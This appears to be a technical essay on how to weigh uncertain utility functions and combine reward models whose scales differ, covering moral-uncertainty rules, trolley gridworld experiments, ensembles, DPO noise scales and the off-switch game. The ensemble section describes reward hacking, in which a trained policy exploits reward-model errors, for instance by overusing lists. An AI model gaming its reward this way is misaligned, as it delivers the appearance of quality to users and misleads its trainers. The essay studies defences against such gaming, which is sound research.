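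Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) gives a case in which changing units makes an agent do worse by the standards of every theory it considers possible. The agent gives two moral theories a probability of one half each. It is about to read an argument that will raise the probability of one of them to, say, 0.6, and it doesn't know which. Afterwards it can go up, which is worth 5 under the theory the argument favoured and 1 under the other, or go down, which is worth 4 under both.

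With two options, equal range and equal variance both reduce to following the more probable theory, so they tell you to go up whatever you read. But suppose the first theory is true. The argument will favour it with probability 0.6, so the expected value of always going up is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4,

compared with 4 for always going down. The same calculation holds if the second theory is true. You can therefore tell in advance that following the rule is worse under both theories, without comparing their units.

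Any fixed exchange rate avoids this result. Let one unit of the second theory count for k units of the first. If the argument favours the first theory, going up gains 0.6 × 1 and loses 0.4 × 3k, so it is worthwhile only if k is below one half. If the argument favours the second, going up gains 0.6k and loses 0.4 × 3, so it is worthwhile only if k is above 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so going up is never worthwhile in both cases.

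A broad rule that covers both possible decisions would treat the theories symmetrically and set k to 1, so you would go down. Gustafsson objects that your choice after reading the argument would then depend partly on a decision you can no longer face. He also doesn't think the designer can simply include all possible options, because total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, has no best option. A larger population could always have more happiness, so the theory's range is infinite.

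MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by weighting options with a fundamental prior, the probabilities the agent had before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson replies that what you ought to do now shouldn't depend on priors you held in the past. This objection is weaker for a machine whose designer can list situations and their frequencies before deployment. But the designer's list then indirectly sets the exchange rate, so a different list would give a different rate.

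### Setting the exchange rate by judgement

A designer could instead choose the rate directly, by judging how much is at stake under each function. Jennifer Carr surveys several ways to do this in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. One is to find a pair of outcomes about which the theories agree and use the difference in value between those outcomes as the unit.

The choice of outcomes on which two theories are normalised to agree can determine which theory dominates. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which values wellbeing per person. If the two agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism dominates almost every real decision, because billions of people are alive, whereas average utilitarianism dominates if they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

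Money seems a more practical unit, and a commenter on Armstrong's post suggested valuing an extra dollar equally under every theory. The commenter then noticed that this rule can end all spending on a theory's goals. Suppose the value of that spending rises with the logarithm of the amount. Spending less makes the next dollar more valuable under the theory, so the rule scales the theory down. This justifies spending even less, until the theory gets nothing.

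Another method is to ask people what an agent should do while it is uncertain, then calculate the exchange rate from their answers. In the example without D, suppose the designer thinks the agent should give up C for A only once the probability of u₂ reaches 90 per cent. The agent makes this switch when the loudness of u₂ is 0.7, so the scale k of u₂ relative to u₁ must satisfy

0.9k / (0.1 + 0.9k) = 0.7,

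which gives k of about 0.26. The agent should then give up C for B when the probability of u₂ falls below about 62 per cent. If the designer thinks this second threshold is badly wrong, the two judgements don't fit a single rate and at least one has to change.

Gustafsson discusses a general version of this method due to the philosopher Stefan Riedener. If someone's judgements under moral uncertainty are consistent enough, they imply an exchange rate. But many sets of judgements are consistent, and Gustafsson sees no reason to prefer one to another. He also reports an objection from MacAskill and others that the method requires people to supply the judgements they wanted help with.

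Gustafsson argues that even a universal scale of moral value wouldn't remove the arbitrariness. Two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice while one assigns values twice as large as the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both equally, so you would have no basis for dividing your confidence between them. A prior over scale has the same problem, since it also assigns probabilities to functions that differ only in size. Gustafsson still thinks maximising expected value at a fixed but arbitrary rate might be the best available approach, because it avoids the loss in his example.

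Carr is more hopeful about exchange rates. She calls the missing unit the "easy" problem and is encouraged by the proposals she surveys, though she accepts that each faces serious objections. She is more worried about theories that only rank options. Such a theory might rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the second gap is any bigger than the first. Numbering the options 3, 2 and 1 would add information that the theory doesn't contain. She suspects that few credible theories are like this, and proposes representing a vague theory by a set of possible utility functions. A designer can similarly test whether the agent's choice is the same for every plausible function.

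### Bargaining and a moral parliament

Bargaining methods imagine the candidate functions as parties who must agree on an option, or else accept a default. Write d₁ and d₂ for the values of the default. Nash bargaining chooses the option, or lottery over options, that makes both parties better off than the default and has the highest value of

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the functions' probabilities. Multiplying u₁ by ten multiplies this product by the same amount for every option, so the designer doesn't need an exchange rate.

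The designer still needs a default. If the parties will toss a coin between A and B unless they agree, each expects 0.5. C gives both of them 0.2 more, so they choose C, and adding D to the list doesn't change their choice. If the default is D itself, the gains are 9 and 0.5 from A, and 9.7 and 0.2 from C. The product of the gains is larger for A, so they choose A. The party with more to lose from the default gets a worse deal, which gives the other party a reason to make threats. If the default is a random option from the list, adding D also changes the choice from C to A.

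The Kalai-Smorodinsky method measures each party's gain as a share of the most it could gain from the default, and equalises the shares as far as possible. With the coin toss as the default, C gives each party 40 per cent of its possible gain. This method also needs no exchange rate, but it depends on each party's best option as well as the default. Armstrong notes that all of these methods, including the simpler normalisation rules, leave some incentive to misreport a utility function unless one function dictates the choice. This matters mainly when the functions come from people who know how the system will use them, rather than from a designer.

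A moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, gives each theory delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and can trade votes, conceding decisions that matter little to their theory in order to win those that matter more. But the idea leaves the voting procedure open. Under simple majority voting, delegates who hold 51 per cent of the seats never need to compromise. A lottery gives small groups some bargaining power, but Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that it also gives a theory with 0.1 per cent of the probability a chance of deciding that the agent presses a button that is disastrous under all the other theories. If the agent holds the lottery often enough, it will eventually press the button.

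### Trolley problems in a gridworld

Ecoffet and Lehman implemented some of these ideas in work first circulated in 2020. They trained small neural networks in grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit between 1 and 10 people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. A utilitarian function counted everyone harmed, while a deontological function counted only harm that the agent caused.

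The trolley experiment first used expected choice-worthiness, the probability-weighted sum of the utilitarian and deontological functions. Diverting the trolley scores −1 under both functions, while doing nothing scores −X under the utilitarian function and 0 under the deontological one. At equal probabilities, the agent should divert the trolley if X is above 2. Multiplying the deontological function by 10 raises this threshold to 11, above the largest X tested. The experiment's plots showed a similarly large effect.

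Nash voting, which is separate from Nash bargaining, works like a small parliament in which a separate network represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent weights the votes by the theories' probabilities and takes the action with the highest total. The networks learn to vote strategically. In the basic trolley problem, both used all their votes on their preferred action, so the more probable theory won whether X was 2 or 10. The method responded somewhat to the stakes when the networks had to save votes for a second trolley problem with an unknown X.

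Another version of the problem offered a compromise.

| | Push a large man in front of the trolley | Divert it towards 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley avoids the worst result for both theories when X is large. Nash voting almost never chose to divert, because the stronger side could impose its first choice. It sometimes chose to divert after training in which the networks didn't know which theory they would face.

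Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative was variance voting, which averages each theory's variance over the situations the agent meets. It doesn't let theories vote strategically. Its results didn't change when the deontological function was multiplied by 10. It also responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the theories had similar probabilities.

It failed when they added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian function and −10 to the deontological one. Neither theory ever favoured this action, but the agent now did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. The effect can be large. In a simplified one-step calculation, with X spread evenly from 1 to 10 and the variance averaged over X, the agent diverts the trolley at X = 10 only if the utilitarian theory's probability is above about 37 per cent. Adding the doomsday action raises that threshold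 to about 78 per cent. This is the problem with option D in a trained agent, and Nash voting didn't have it.

Deleting actions that are worse under every theory would solve the problem in this example. But as Ecoffet and Lehman note, adding a third theory under which doomsday is good would bring the action back, however improbable that theory was.

They also found a problem that arises only when an agent acts in several steps. In one grid, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Standard Q-learning estimated values for each theory as if that theory would control the next step, so the utilitarian theory voted to lie and was then outvoted on the push. The agent lied but did not push the man, which was worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Estimating the value of each action under the policy the agent would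 follow largely prevented this.

The experiments show how the methods can fail, but not how often. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the utility functions by hand, trained each variant once, and in unstable cases reported the plot they judged most representative. They also built an example in which their variance method can never settle on a policy.

Later work has mostly reformulated the problem. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) replaces the theories' probabilities with a priority ranking that allows ties. Strict priority needs no exchange rate, but it lets the smallest gain under a higher-priority theory outweigh any loss under a lower-priority one. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) favours keeping separate reward functions for different ethical values, since a child's welfare may matter more than a promise in one situation and less in another. That counts against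 using one fixed exchange rate between moral considerations in every situation. *Accounting for Context* (2026) instead considers adjusting the theories' probabilities to the context.

### Which rule to use

The right method depends mainly on what the designer knows about the options and who will have to accept the result.

| Situation | Method | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| There is good reason to think that some difference matters equally under every function | Use that difference as the unit | Whether another plausible unit reverses the choice |
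| The options form a short, fixed list with many near-duplicates | Equal range | Whether one extreme option sets the scale |
| The natural alternative to the agent is arbitrary or random behaviour | Equal mean-to-maximum | Whether any function has mostly good or mostly bad options |
| The agent will make many decisions of known kinds and frequencies | Equal variance, averaged over situations | How much rare disasters contribute |
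| The functions belong to real people with an agreed fallback | Nash bargaining | Whether anyone can make the fallback worse |
| There are few decisions, with high stakes, and people can judge them | An exchange rate set by judgement | Whether a second judgement implies the same rate |

A designer should remove impossible options before applying a statistical rule, then add and remove a few unattractive ones to see whether the choice changes. It also helps to convert each rule's result into an exchange rate. If every plausible rate leads to the same option, the designer doesn't need to choose between the rules. Otherwise the designer should pick one rule, record the rate it implies, and keep that rate fixed while the agent learns and acts.

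## Combining reward models and annotators whose units differ

An engineer who trains a language model may have several sources of reward, such as different reward models, annotators of differing reliability, or groups of users who want different things. Each source can have its own offset and scale, so combining them requires an exchange rate, as combining utility functions does. Scale matters even with a single reward model, because the usual training objective weighs reward against a penalty for changing the language model.

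### Reward scale under a KL penalty

Engineers call the language model they are training the policy. They usually try to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy and λ is the KL coefficient. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward model, which a policy can exploit more easily once it has moved far from its starting point.

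For each prompt x, the best policy is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes λ ln Z(x) − λ × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π\*.

The reward enters only as r/λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient λ. For the question about the president of South Africa, suppose the answer Zuma has a reward of 1 and the answer Ramaphosa has a reward of 3, and the starting policy gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

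| Rewards | KL coefficient | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 6 and 8 | 1 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 93% | 1.27 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 93% | 1.27 |

Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the best policy, because dividing by Z(x) cancels the constant. The table shows the best policy, though real training may stop before reaching it. A reported KL coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

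Training normally uses the same coefficient for every prompt, so the policy moves furthest on the prompts with the largest reward gaps. In the earlier example of annotators who noticed spelling mistakes but not dangerous drug doses, the gap was 4.6 for spelling and 0.2 for doses. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of correct spelling by about 99 and the odds of the correct dose by about 1.2.

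Engineers with a single reward model can avoid the problem of units by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This choice depends only on the order of the rewards. If they use several reward models, they have to combine the scores before choosing a response, so the units matter.

### Constants that differ between reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward by exploiting a reward model's errors. If the models make different errors, a cautious combination such as the minimum or the median can discount a score that only one of them inflates.

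They point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless when the models add different constants to their scores for the same prompt, which can happen because comparisons don't determine those constants. The table gives an example with three reward models and two responses, A and B. The last two columns add 3 to the second model's scores and 1 to the third's, which doesn't change how well any model fits the comparisons.

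| | A | B | A, constants added | B, constants added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Second model | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Third model | −1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Mean | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.43 | 1.23 |
| Median | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Minimum | −1.2 | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |

The constants reverse the choice under both the median and the minimum. A's mean is still 0.2 higher, because the average of the three constants is the same for both responses.

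Eisenstein and colleagues remove this freedom with a regulariser. From the log-likelihood of the comparisons they subtract

η × E[(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²],

where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose, y⁻ is the one she rejected and η is a small positive number. (The paper prints a plus sign, but since training maximises this objective, only a minus sign pulls the sums towards zero.) For a single pair, the model can meet this demand at no cost by subtracting the average of the two rewards from each, since that leaves the gap between them alone. The A and B columns on the left of the table already have this form.

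The regulariser fixes the offset but not the scale. Suppose the third model's scores are ten times as large, so that A scores −12 and B scores 12. The next table shows which response each rule selects.

| Rule | Each pair sums to zero | Constants added | Third model's scores times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | A | B |
| Median | A | B | A |
| Minimum | B | A | B |

Adding a constant to a model's rewards doesn't change which of two responses has the higher mean reward, but one model with a much larger scale can determine the result. If each model's rewards for the two responses are shifted to sum to zero, the median of an odd number of models is higher for the response that most of them score higher, whatever their scales. After the same shift, the minimum is higher for whichever response is scored higher by the model with the largest gap between its two rewards, even though taking the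 minimum looks cautious.

### What the ensemble experiments tested

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues ran experiments with T5, a family of language models that are small by later standards. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times to produce reward models. They used best-of-n sampling to select summaries of Reddit posts, and used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy. Ensembles of five separately pretrained models won 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and an average of 85.3 per cent for single reward models.

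These figures are weak evidence about the regulariser, because both ensembles combined their scores by the mean, and adding a constant to a member's scores does not change how the mean ranks outputs. The members probably also differed little in scale, since they had the same architecture and training data. The minimum did worse overall than the other rules, which mostly differed little from each other.

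For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies at several KL coefficients and plotted the judge's reward against the KL divergence. This is a good way to compare reward models whose scales differ, because doubling a model's rewards has the same effect as halving the coefficient. It moves each point along the model's curve but doesn't change the curve.

Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. The ensemble members shared this error, so adjusting their offsets or scales would not have exposed it.

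Later methods handle the constant differently. Fang and colleagues use two thresholds to set both the constant and the scale. Other methods cancel the constant by turning rewards into probabilities or by using only differences between rewards.

### Rewards as chances of being preferred

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model that adapts to each user. An encoder network takes a few of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarises her preferences. The reward r(s, z) depends on z and the response or situation s, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses this reward to predict her choices.

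They found that different values of z produced rewards of vastly different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. Their example compares rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 50 and 0, but both pairs have a gap of 50, so it shows a change of offset, not scale. Changing the rewards from 100 and 50 to 10 and 5 would be a change of scale. That would lower the predicted chance of choosing the better option only from almost 1 to 0.993, so a very consistent user's answers hardly distinguish the two scales.

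Their remedy replaces the raw reward with the average chance of being preferred:

R(s, z) = E[σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z))],

where s′ ranges over other situations in the data. Any constant cancels in the difference, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to two users, comparing each option with all three, itself included.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Best minus worst |
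|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user, raw reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First user, chance of being preferred | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Second user, raw reward | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Second user, chance of being preferred | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The second user's range is now 1.6 times the first's, down from ten times. The method gives nearly the same range to all users who rarely make mistakes. A noisy user still gets a smaller range, so more consistent users still have more influence, but only up to a limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, training can multiply the policy's odds between two responses by at most e^(1/λ).

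The drawback is that large gaps become nearly indistinguishable. If the second user's best option were worth 100 instead of 20, her three chances would be the same to two decimal places. She would then prefer a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best option and an 80 per cent chance of the worst to the middle option for certain, since the gamble is worth 20 and the middle option 10. Under the new rewards, the gamble is worth 0.30 and the middle option 0.50, which reverses her choice. The new rewards also depend on the comparison set. Adding options that fall between the worst and the middle one widens the gap between those two, although her preferences haven't changed.

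Poddar and colleagues tested the scaled rewards in simulated control tasks with artificial users. In a maze where users wanted the agent to reach different goals, the agent succeeded more often with the scaled rewards than with raw rewards or with each user's rewards divided by the largest reward in the data. Dividing by the mean worked very badly, probably because the mean depends on the arbitrary offset. The mean can be close to zero, and dividing by a negative mean reverses the order of the options. In a task where a robot arm moves a box, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as the new method.

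They also trained reward models on language data, using GPT-2 and Llama 2. In one dataset, one artificial user always chose the more helpful response and the other always chose the more honest one. The dataset left out pairs on which they agreed. The GPT-2 version predicted 74.8 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 49.8 per cent for a standard Bradley-Terry model. With four users, the figures were 61.5 and 53.5 per cent. These results show that the encoder can tell users apart, but like the benchmark scores of Fang and colleagues, they don't test scale. The scaled rewards were used only in the control tasks.

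### One reward function and annotators of differing precision

Instead of giving each user her own reward, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward function and differ in their choice precision. The chance that annotator a prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(β(a) × (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

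When two responses differ in reward by 1, an annotator with precision 0.5 chooses the better one 62 per cent of the time, and an annotator with precision 2 chooses it 88 per cent of the time. The precision β(a) is a weighted sum of facts about the annotator, such as age and education. Votes don't determine the unit of reward, so the model fixes it by setting the weight on one of these facts to 1.

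The model changes how much each vote counts as evidence. When the reward gap is small, the information in a vote is proportional to β(a)², so one vote from the more precise of the two annotators carries as much information as 16 from the other. This weighting is sensible if both annotators want the same thing. But suppose an annotator agrees with the shared reward function on half the prompts and wants the exact opposite on the other half, with gaps of the same size. Her best-fitting precision is zero, so her votes get no weight, even if she never makes a mistake. If she disagrees on most prompts, her fitted precision is negative, which the paper interprets as non-expert or adversarial behaviour.

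Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The table shows some estimated effects on precision, each relative to a baseline group.

| Annotator | Effect on precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
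| Located in the United States | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used language models directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

The paper treats these as differences in rationality, but they could also reflect how close each group's values are to the pooled reward function. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the theory assumes independent comparisons but each person supplied about 28 on average.

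The researchers then used the reward model for best-of-n sampling, on 805 prompts with up to 128 answers each. Choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, instead of the highest estimated reward, improved the score from a separate reward model in 17 of 20 comparisons. With 60 answers per prompt, the score rose from 276.2 to 281.9. Both methods used the same fitted rewards, so the result supports taking uncertainty into account but doesn't show that modelling annotators' precision helped.

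### A temperature for each value group

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, allow both the reward and the noise to vary. They sort judgements into groups according to the values behind them, and give each group k its own temperature uₖ, the reciprocal of choice precision. The chance of preferring y₁ is

σ((rₖ(y₁) − rₖ(y₂)) / uₖ).

If a judgement belongs to several groups, the method averages those groups' temperatures. The test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 comparisons between assistant responses, with seven value groups such as "information seeking" and "justice and rights". The model picked the preferred response 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 63 per cent for three other methods.

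They also checked calibration, meaning whether events the model predicts with a given probability happen that often. On a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, perfect calibration gives a line with a slope of 1. The average slope across the seven groups was 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The other methods' averages were 0.96, 1.13 and 1.20.

Votes determine only the ratio of reward to temperature, so good calibration doesn't identify a group's reward scale. The shared network and a penalty on its group-specific parameters may still favour one scale.

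The scale matters if an engineer uses the rewards to train a policy. With λ = 1, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature raises the gap to 4 and the multiplier to 55. Dividing the rewards by the temperature before training makes the two cases equal, but it also gives more influence to groups whose members answer consistently. An engineer who uses the model of Liu and colleagues has the same choice between r and β(a) × r.

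### A noise scale for each prompt

Annotators may also be less consistent on some prompts than on others, for example because a question is unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, adjust for this within direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

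r(x, y) = λ × ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ × ln Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's reward to get D. Training then minimises the average of −ln σ(D), which has no leftover constant for a regulariser to remove.

In the data that Khorasani and colleagues use, annotators also say how strongly they prefer a response. The method turns this into a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences, and learns a noise scale q for each prompt. The paper compares two losses:

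- whole-residual: −ln σ((D − m)/q)
- advantage-only: −ln σ(D/q − m)

The loss is low when the number inside σ is large. The table gives that number for a reward gap of 1.5 and a margin of 1.

| Noise scale q | Whole-residual | Advantage-only |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Under the whole-residual loss, the number is positive whenever the reward gap exceeds the margin, and q changes only how sharply the loss responds. Under the advantage-only loss, the gap must exceed q times the margin for the number to be positive, so a noisier prompt needs a larger reward gap.

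Most prompts in the data have only one comparison, which is not enough to estimate a separate q for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore divide the prompts into five parts and train five pilot policies, each on a different four of the parts. They use each pilot to compute the reward gaps for the part left out of its training. They then train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt, and keep it fixed while training the final policy.

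The network's output q must lie between ½ and 2, its geometric mean over the training prompts must be 1, and training penalises the average of (ln q)². Each rule is symmetric between a factor and its reciprocal, so the designer can write the model in terms of either noise or precision without changing the rules. The limits ½ and 2 are equally far from 1 in logarithms, and their geometric mean is 1. Because ln(1/q) = −ln q, the penalty for doubling the noise scale is the same as for halving it, (ln 2)² or about 0.48. A penalty of (q − 1)² would be 1 for doubling but only 0.25 for halving. An arithmetic mean would also be asymmetric, since the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, as in the two-envelopes problem.

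The penalty works like a lognormal prior on q with a median of 1, cut off at ½ and 2. Such a prior has a finite mean, so it can't be paradoxical. The limits also mean one prompt's noise scale can be at most four times another's. The geometric mean fixes the overall unit, because the network can't double q for every prompt at once.

Margins can sometimes reveal q. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, and write s for the number (D − m)/q in each comparison. The reward gaps cancel in the sum

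s(A, B) + s(B, C) − s(A, C) = (m(A, C) − m(A, B) − m(B, C))/q.

If the margins are 1, 1 and 1, the right side is −1/q, which gives q. If A's margin over C is 2 instead, the right side is zero for every q, so q can't be determined. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the margins determine q if and only if no assignment of one number to each response reproduces all the margins as differences. A single comparison never meets this condition. The theorem also assumes that the values of s are known, which they aren't in practice. Because it relies on declared margins, it assumes that "much better" represents the same difference in reward each time. Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the fitted q equals the annotators' noise, since it can also reflect the pilots' errors.

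Response length also affects q. The log-probability ratio is a sum over tokens (words or parts of words), so variation in length can make some prompts look noisier. One version of the method divides each response's ratio by its number of tokens, which changes the unit to reward per token.

Khorasani and colleagues tested this version, with the whole-residual loss, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The trained model's win rates against a matching DPO model were 68.0 and 65.3 per cent on two sets of prompts from the preference dataset HelpSteer3, with the Skywork reward model as judge and ties counted as half a win. Its responses were also shorter on average. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared responses with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo, its length-adjusted win rate was 21.6 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for DPO. The gains come from margins, noise scales and length normalisation together,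 so they don't show how much the noise scale contributed.

### What a test for the swap paradox would measure

None of these experiments tests trained reward models for the swap paradox. Such a test would have to examine how a system combines rewards. A single reward model gives each response one number, so its scores can't support swapping A for B and also B for A. The mean of an ensemble can't either, as long as each model's scale stays the same across comparisons.

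An experimenter could first measure how often reward models disagree in a way that makes the paradox possible. For each prompt, she would subtract the reward of a reference response, such as "I don't know", from the rewards of the others to remove each model's additive constant. For each pair of responses, A and B, that every model scores above the reference, she would average the ratio of B to A over the models, and then the ratio of A to B. If both averages exceed 1, a system that used the current response as its unit would recommend swapping A for B and also B for A. For example, if one model gives A 1 and B 2, and another gives A 4 and B 2, both ratios average 1.25, although A has the higher mean reward (2.5, compared with 2 for B). The ratios depend on the reference response, so she should repeat the calculation with several.

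She would then test the system itself by presenting A as the current response and B as the alternative, and later swapping them. The main result would be how often the system recommends a change both times. Groups of three responses are also worth testing, because a system that rescales every model's scores separately for each pair can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, just as an agent with a narrow normalisation rule can.

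Double swaps can have other causes, such as a language model judge that favours whichever response comes second. Eisenstein and colleagues showed their judge each pair in both orders for this reason. To separate the causes, the experimenter could fix each model's scale and repeat the test. Only the double swaps caused by changing units should then disappear.

Testing for a paradoxical prior would require sampling many reward models from a posterior. A finite sample always has a finite mean, so it can't show the paradox itself. The experimenter would check whether the mean scale settles as she draws more samples, as Ghosh and colleagues did for logistic regression. She could apply the same thick-tailed prior to two datasets, one in which some set of rewards explains every vote and one with enough contrary votes to rule that out. If the theory carries over to reward models, the mean should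 keep growing with the first dataset and settle with the second.

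## Acting, asking and playing safe when the scale is uncertain

An agent that makes many decisions has to use the same unit in all of them. In the earlier example, option B is worth twice as much as option A under the first utility function and half as much under the second, and the two functions are equally likely. If an agent starts with A and always measures value in units of the option it holds, it values B at 1.25. It pays a fee worth 0.1 of A to exchange A for B, and expects to gain 0.15. Once it holds B, it values A at 1.25 and pays a fee worth 0.1 of B to switch back.

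The agent is back where it started but has paid two fees, so it loses whichever function is right. If the first function is right, the second fee was worth 0.2 of A and the round trip cost 0.3 of A in total. If the second function is right, the round trip cost 0.15 of A. Ten round trips would cost three times the value of A in the first case and one and a half times in the second.

An agent that keeps its weights fixed avoids this loss, even if the weights are badly chosen. Rescale each function so that the gap between A and B is 1, and let L be the first function's loudness (its probability times its scale, as a share of the total). Exchanging A for B gains L − (1 − L) = 2L − 1, and exchanging B for A gains 1 − 2L. These gains sum to zero for any L, so they can't both exceed the fee.

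A designer can break this rule by accident. In the booking example, the time function gives the train 10, the bus 6 and staying at home 0, while the money function gives them 2, 5 and 0. Suppose time has a probability of 0.55 and the assistant rescales each function to run from 0 to 1 over the options on today's list. If the list includes staying at home, the bus is better by 0.05. If it doesn't, the train is better by 0.1. If staying at home is on the list some days and not others, the assistant will keep changing the booking, and paying for each change, though it has learned nothing about the traveller.

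### Updating loudness

The agent should still change its weights when it learns something. Evidence changes the probability of each candidate but not its scale, so the agent multiplies each loudness by the probability of the evidence under that candidate and rescales:

new Lₘ = Lₘ × P(e | m) / Σⱼ Lⱼ × P(e | j).

Suppose the assistant starts with equal probabilities and the original values. The range is 10 for time and 5 for money, so time has a loudness of 2/3. The assistant then sees the traveller walk for twenty minutes to save a taxi fare. It had given this a probability of 0.2 if she cares about time and 0.6 if she cares about money.

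| | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness before | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the walk | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Loudness after | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Before the walk, the train scores 0.80 and the bus 0.73. Afterwards the train scores 0.64 and the bus 0.84, so the assistant changes the booking. It would get the same result by updating the probability of time from one half to one quarter and then multiplying by the original ranges.

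Paying a cancellation fee looks a little like the repeated swap, but here the assistant has learned something between booking and cancelling. Fallenstein and Stiennon have the agent compare complete strategies, such as booking the train and changing to the bus if the traveller turns out to care about money. With fixed weights, the agent adopts this strategy only if the expected benefit of changing exceeds the expected fee.

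### What a veto is worth

Fallenstein and Stiennon point out an important difference between uncertainty about preferences and a conflict between people. An uncertain agent can look for evidence about which preferences are correct, for example by asking, but a society can't find out which of its members is right.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the simplest kind of question. A robot is considering an action whose utility to a person is U. The robot doesn't know U, but the person does. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action exactly when U is positive, so asking yields the larger of U and 0. Compared with the robot's best alternative, asking is worth

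E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign.

Suppose U has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Without asking, the robot expects 0 whatever it does. With a veto, the person cuts off the negative half of the distribution, and the average of what remains is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. If the mean is μ, asking is worth

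σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the corresponding cumulative probability. The value falls to 0.08σ when the mean is one standard deviation from zero, and to less than 0.01σ when it is two.

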